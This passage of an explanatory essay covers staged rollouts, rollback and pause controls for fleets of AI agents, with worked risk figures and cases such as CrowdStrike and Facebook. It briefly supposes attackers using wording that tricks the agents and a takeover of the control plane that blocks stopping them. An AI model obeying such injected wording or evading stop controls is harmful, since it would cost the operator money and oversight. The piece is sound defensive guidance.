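| Share of fleet in the trial | Sessions in a day | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Faulty sessions at that rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 18% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 86% | 2 | 18% |
| 5% | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 | 63% |
| 10% | 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 20 | 86% |

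Adding a second stage greatly reduces the expected number of faulty sessions, but it delays the full rollout by a day. If the organization goes straight from 1% to everyone, there is about a 14% chance that it misses the fault on the first day and has 200 faulty sessions on the second, so the expected total over two days is about 29. If it goes from 1% to 10% first, the expected total falls to about five, because the 10% group is almost certain to reveal the fault before everyone gets the prompt.

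These figures hold only if somebody recognizes a faulty session and the old prompt never causes the same fault. If the old prompt already fails once per 1,000 sessions and the new one fails twice per 1,000, the trial group will have about four failures instead of the usual two. A rule that stops the rollout at five or more failures would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, but would catch the doubling only 37% of the time. To detect a change in how often an existing fault occurs, the organization needs a larger group or a longer trial.

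The trial group also has to resemble the fleet. A hundred copies that serve only English-speaking customers won't reveal a mistake in the German prompt. Grok's February instruction affected only questions about misinformation, so a small random trial could have missed it. Even a brief trial would probably have revealed the May change.

Facebook tested changes to its servers' configuration in stages. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang, Kooburat and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a change goes first to 20 servers and then to a full cluster of thousands. At each stage, software compares the servers that have the change with servers that still have the old configuration, using measures such as how often users click. The tests took about ten minutes.

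Some faults still got through. A change can work on 20 servers but overload a shared database when thousands use it, which is one reason to include the larger stage. Similarly, a prompt that makes each refund agent look up every order twice might work well in a trial of 50 copies but overwhelm the order system with 5,000. Other faults appear only when another system fails. About a fifth of the configuration incidents that Tang and colleagues studied came from valid changes that exposed bugs in existing code, much as CrowdStrike's rule did nine years later.

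Automatic rollback restores the previous version when the trial group's results cross a preset limit, without waiting for a person to notice the problem. But it can't recover money that the agents have already paid out. Returning to an earlier version can also make things worse, as Knight Capital found when its losses grew after staff returned to older code. Nor does rollback help a machine that is too broken to receive the old version. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but it took ten days, until July 29, for about 99% of its customers' Windows machines to come back online. Each agent client should therefore keep its last working configuration and return to it if the new one won't start, without waiting for the control plane.

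### When a fix can't wait

Staging also delays good changes. Suppose attackers have found wording that tricks the agents and use it successfully in one of every 1,000 sessions. The organization has a new prompt that stops the attack. If it gives this prompt to 1% of the fleet for a day, then 10% for a day, and then the whole fleet, about 380 attacks succeed during those two days.

If each stage lasts 30 minutes instead, only about eight attacks succeed. The 1% group handles about 42 sessions in that time, which gives a 99% chance of revealing a fault that affects one session in ten but only a 4% chance of revealing one that affects one in 1,000. During an attack, it is reasonable to accept a higher risk of missing rare faults in exchange for a faster rollout. The organization can keep watching for those faults after everyone has the fix.

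CrowdStrike could probably have prevented most of the damage with a trial this short, because its faulty file crashed machines outright. The file was a routine update to collect information about possible new attack techniques, not an emergency fix, and it took the fast route because all detection rules did. An organization should decide whether each change is urgent and record who made that decision.

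Some emergencies don't require a new prompt. If the attack works through the email tool, the retailer can disable that tool across the fleet and then test the new prompt at normal speed. It makes sense to let one person disable a tool or pause the agents, but to require two people to approve deleting copies or giving them more access. A mistaken pause loses some hours of work, and staff can undo it. Microsoft similarly lets an agent's sponsor disable it but not turn it back on.

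A pause can still harm the business. If the refund agents stop on the busiest day of the year, customers wait, and an attacker who wants to cause disruption may only need access to the pause button. The retailer should limit who can use it and practice restarting the fleet.

### Should every copy be the same?

If all copies of an agent have the same configuration, one flaw can affect them all. An organization could reduce this risk by running different models, prompts or clients in different parts of the fleet. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed only Windows machines, so a company that also had Macs and Linux servers still had some working computers.

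Stryker's experience is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its products on Linux and on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026). But many of these products ran separately from the corporate network, and some ran on customers' own equipment. This separation may have protected them more than the different software did.

Splitting a fleet between configurations makes it less likely that every agent stops, but it doesn't automatically reduce the average damage. Suppose any configuration has a 2% chance of a disabling fault in a given year. If the whole fleet runs one configuration, there is a 2% chance that it all stops. If each half runs a different configuration and faults are independent, there is about a 4% chance that at least one half stops, but only a 0.04% chance that both stop in the same year. The expected loss is the same in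 both cases.

The two configurations also need twice as much testing. If the same staff have to test both and the chance of a fault in each rises from 2% to 3%, the expected loss is 50% higher than with a single configuration. The faults may also not be independent, since both configurations may use the same order system or contain the same mistaken refund rule.

Using a variety of configurations increases the risk of some kinds of harm. An attacker who wants to stop all refunds has to defeat every configuration, but one who wants to copy the customer database has to defeat only the weakest. If the retailer adds a second model that is easier to trick, it becomes better protected against an outage but more vulnerable to a leak. The large differences between models in Gray Swan's cheating tests suggest that this added risk could be substantial.

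Most fleets are probably better off keeping one well-tested configuration for each job and dividing control over it. The retailer could split its 5,000 copies into five equal groups with the same prompt but separate administrator accounts and signing keys. An attacker who stole one group's account and key could then reach only 1,000 copies, and the retailer would still have just one prompt to test. This protection would fail if one account could reset the other administrators' passwords, because an attacker who stole that account could reach all five groups.

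Using different software is more valuable where one part of the system checks another, such as when a reviewer runs on a different model from the agent. The retailer also needs a way to stop its agents without relying on the control plane, such as canceling their credentials in the payment system. Otherwise, someone who takes over the control plane could keep the retailer from stopping the agents.
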